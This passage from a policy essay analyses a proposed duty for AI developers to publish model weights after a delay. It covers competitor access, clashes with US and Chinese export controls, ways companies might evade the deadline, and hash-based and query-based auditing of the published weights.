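The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates large online platforms, does not list general-purpose AI models among the services it covers. The EU could pass a separate law requiring access. Under the *Slovak Telekom* judgment, if a company already has such a legal duty, its competitors don't have to prove that access is indispensable. Zapata Sevilla sees this as a reason not to pass such a law, but the lighter burden of proof would suit someone who wanted to help competitors quickly.

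Unlike publication, access of this kind can be sold to a named competitor on conditions, such as strict security or a ban on distillation, and withdrawn if the competitor breaks them. The developer may not have to hand over the weights. If it does, a duty of confidentiality can preserve the trade secret, which publication would destroy. Access would therefore serve a start-up that needs a reliable supplier, with much less legal difficulty than publication. It would do little for independent researchers, or for a government that wants to run the model on its own machines without the developer's permission.

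### Conflict with export controls

A publication deadline could require a company to do what an export rule forbids. A June 2026 order required a licence to export Anthropic's Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The order led Anthropic to disable both models. Anthropic could not have posted their weights on a public website under that order, because foreigners could have downloaded them.

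The order's usefulness would have depended on the length of the publication delay. Fable 5 had apparently been out for about three days when the order came, so if developers had been required to publish weights on the day of release, the government would have been restricting a model that anyone could already download. With a three-month delay, the weights would have been due in September, after the Commerce Department had lifted the controls.

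A publication law should therefore say whether the publication deadline or export controls take priority. It could pause the deadline for as long as a model needs an export licence, but then officials could postpone publication indefinitely, and a company that wanted to keep its weights private might lobby for controls on its own product. Having the pause expire after a few months unless officials renewed it and published their reasons would reduce that problem. However, adversaries would then learn which models the government was worried about.

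Export rules are much less effective once weights are public. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) argues that controlling the spread of public weights would be nearly impossible without very invasive surveillance or censorship, and that a Senate bill to keep out Chinese models would face the same difficulty. Hardware is easier to control, because a powerful chip has to physically cross a border. Chip restrictions could stop some foreign groups from running the largest published models, but not anyone who already has enough chips or can rent them.

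An American rule of January 2025 restricted exports of certain advanced closed models but exempted open-weight ones. According to Nobel and colleagues, officials had judged that the damage to American innovation from restricting open models would outweigh the damage prevented elsewhere. The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal that May. If Congress combined a similar exemption with a twelve-month deadline for publishing weights, export controls on a model would end after a year, whether or not the model had become less dangerous.

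Freedom of speech complicates both laws that forbid publication and laws that require it. In the *Bernstein* cases, federal courts treated computer source code as speech and ruled against export restrictions on publishing it, although the appeals court later withdrew its opinion. Nobody knows whether weights, which people can't read, would get the same protection. If they did, the government would find it harder to stop developers from publishing them, but a developer that didn't want to publish could argue that a duty to do so forced it to speak.

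On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and would give new open-source exports a simplified licence. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

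If China adopts the draft, models such as Kimi K3 should stay available, but even a simplified licence would let officials delay or refuse a new release. Moonshot AI could keep selling access abroad while the weights of its next model stayed in China. Open-weight models might fall further behind, which would make an American deadline more valuable. The United States could also require a Chinese developer to publish a model before China had allowed it.

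### How developers could avoid a deadline

**Keeping the best models internal.** A deadline that starts at release never applies to an unreleased model. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The reported reason was safety, though Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. A publication deadline would add a commercial reason to keep models internal, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which reason had mattered more.

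The law could start the delay when a developer first makes substantial internal use of a model, such as for research on its successor. Without a safety exemption, this would force companies to publish models that their own staff thought too dangerous to offer even through a monitored service. It would also be harder to defend in court, because a developer that never sells a model receives no permission to sell in return for its secrets. A milder rule would require developers to register powerful internal models and let government testers examine them. Competitors would gain nothing from this, but legislators would learn how many models the publication deadline didn't cover.

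A company could also sell an internal model's work, such as drugs it designed or software it wrote, without selling access to the model. Counting such sales as release would close this loophole, but a broad definition would cover almost anything that a developer's employees made with an internal assistant.

If a law applied only to models still on sale twelve months after release, a developer could avoid it by retiring each model after eleven. Many companies would avoid the requirement without trying, since they replace their leading models faster than that. The duty to publish should therefore begin at release and continue after the model is retired. It would then cover models like Grok 3, which xAI has retired but apparently still not published.

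A developer might also delete the weights or claim to have lost them. The law could require it to deposit an encrypted copy with a public custodian on the day of release. The custodian would soon hold every leading model, making it a major target for spies. The developer could keep the encryption key or split it among several institutions, though one of them might lose its part. Because of *Monsanto*, if the government promises to keep the deposited copy secret, it should also say when that promise ends.

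Frequent updates are less of a problem if every version has its own deadline. A developer that changed its model each month would have to publish one version a month, each a year after its release. If new versions kept the original model's deadline, a safety fix issued in the eleventh month would become public a month later, and developers might hold back such fixes. The law could exempt versions that few customers had used, since publishing dozens of nearly identical files would have little benefit.

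A developer might publish a weaker version of its model, either by releasing a smaller one under the same name or by leaving out the last stages of training. xAI published Grok 1 as a base model, without its training for conversation, and doing the same would easily satisfy a carelessly worded rule. Legislators could require developers to publish the exact weights that served customers, at the same numerical precision, with the code needed to run them. Many products send different requests to different models, so the duty would have to cover every one of those models.

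A more detailed publication rule would make the law longer and expose more trade secrets. A simpler rule would accept any version of the model that matched the original on a set of tests, but the developer could train a weaker model to do well on those tests.

**Moving abroad.** A law that applied only to companies based in one country would encourage them to leave. It could instead cover any model sold to customers there, as the EU's AI Act does, but developers might then withdraw from the market. According to research cited in the First Circuit's opinion, some tobacco companies responded to Canadian disclosure rules by leaving the market, and others changed the recipes they sold there to avoid disclosing certain ingredients. An AI company could similarly offer a small country only its older models. Few companies would abandon American customers so readily, although they might threaten to.

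Export controls are more useful before publication than after. While the weights are still secret, the American government can refuse to let a company send them to a foreign subsidiary. It can't easily stop engineers from moving abroad and training a new model, but they would need a very large supply of chips.

### Checking the published weights

Someone would have to confirm that the published weights were the ones customers had used. Part of this is easy. On the day of release, the developer could compute a hash of the weights, a short string that identifies them, using a more secure function than SHA-1. It could give the hash to a regulator without revealing the weights. At the deadline, anyone could hash the published files and compare the results. A mismatch would show that the developer had changed something.

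A match would prove only that the developer had published the files it registered, which might be for a weaker model than the one it sold. Auditors could test for this by buying access through ordinary accounts, so that the developer couldn't recognise them and treat them differently. They would ask the model a set of questions while it was on sale, then compare its answers with those of the published version. They would also need the system prompt and other settings to make the comparison fair.

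The comparison can't be exact because small differences between chips sometimes change an answer. Suppose the genuine model repeats 99% of its recorded answers and a weaker substitute repeats 95%. On 200 questions, the auditors should expect 198 matches from the genuine model and 190 from the substitute, a difference that chance could hide. On 2,000 questions, they should expect 1,980 and 1,900, a gap that chance would almost never produce. These rates are invented, and a substitute trained on the original's answers might match more often, but the auditors could easily ask more questions.

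Before publication, only a public body with legal powers could inspect the developer's servers to see which files they loaded. In the United States that body might be CAISI, which already tests models but would need inspectors and the right to enter data centres. In Europe it could be the AI Office. The same body should hold the hashes and recorded answers, because a developer shouldn't keep the only evidence against itself.

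After publication, hosting companies and competitors could do much of the compliance checking without government funding. A host that received a degraded model would soon hear customers complain that the developer's own version was better, and would have a strong incentive to report the difference.
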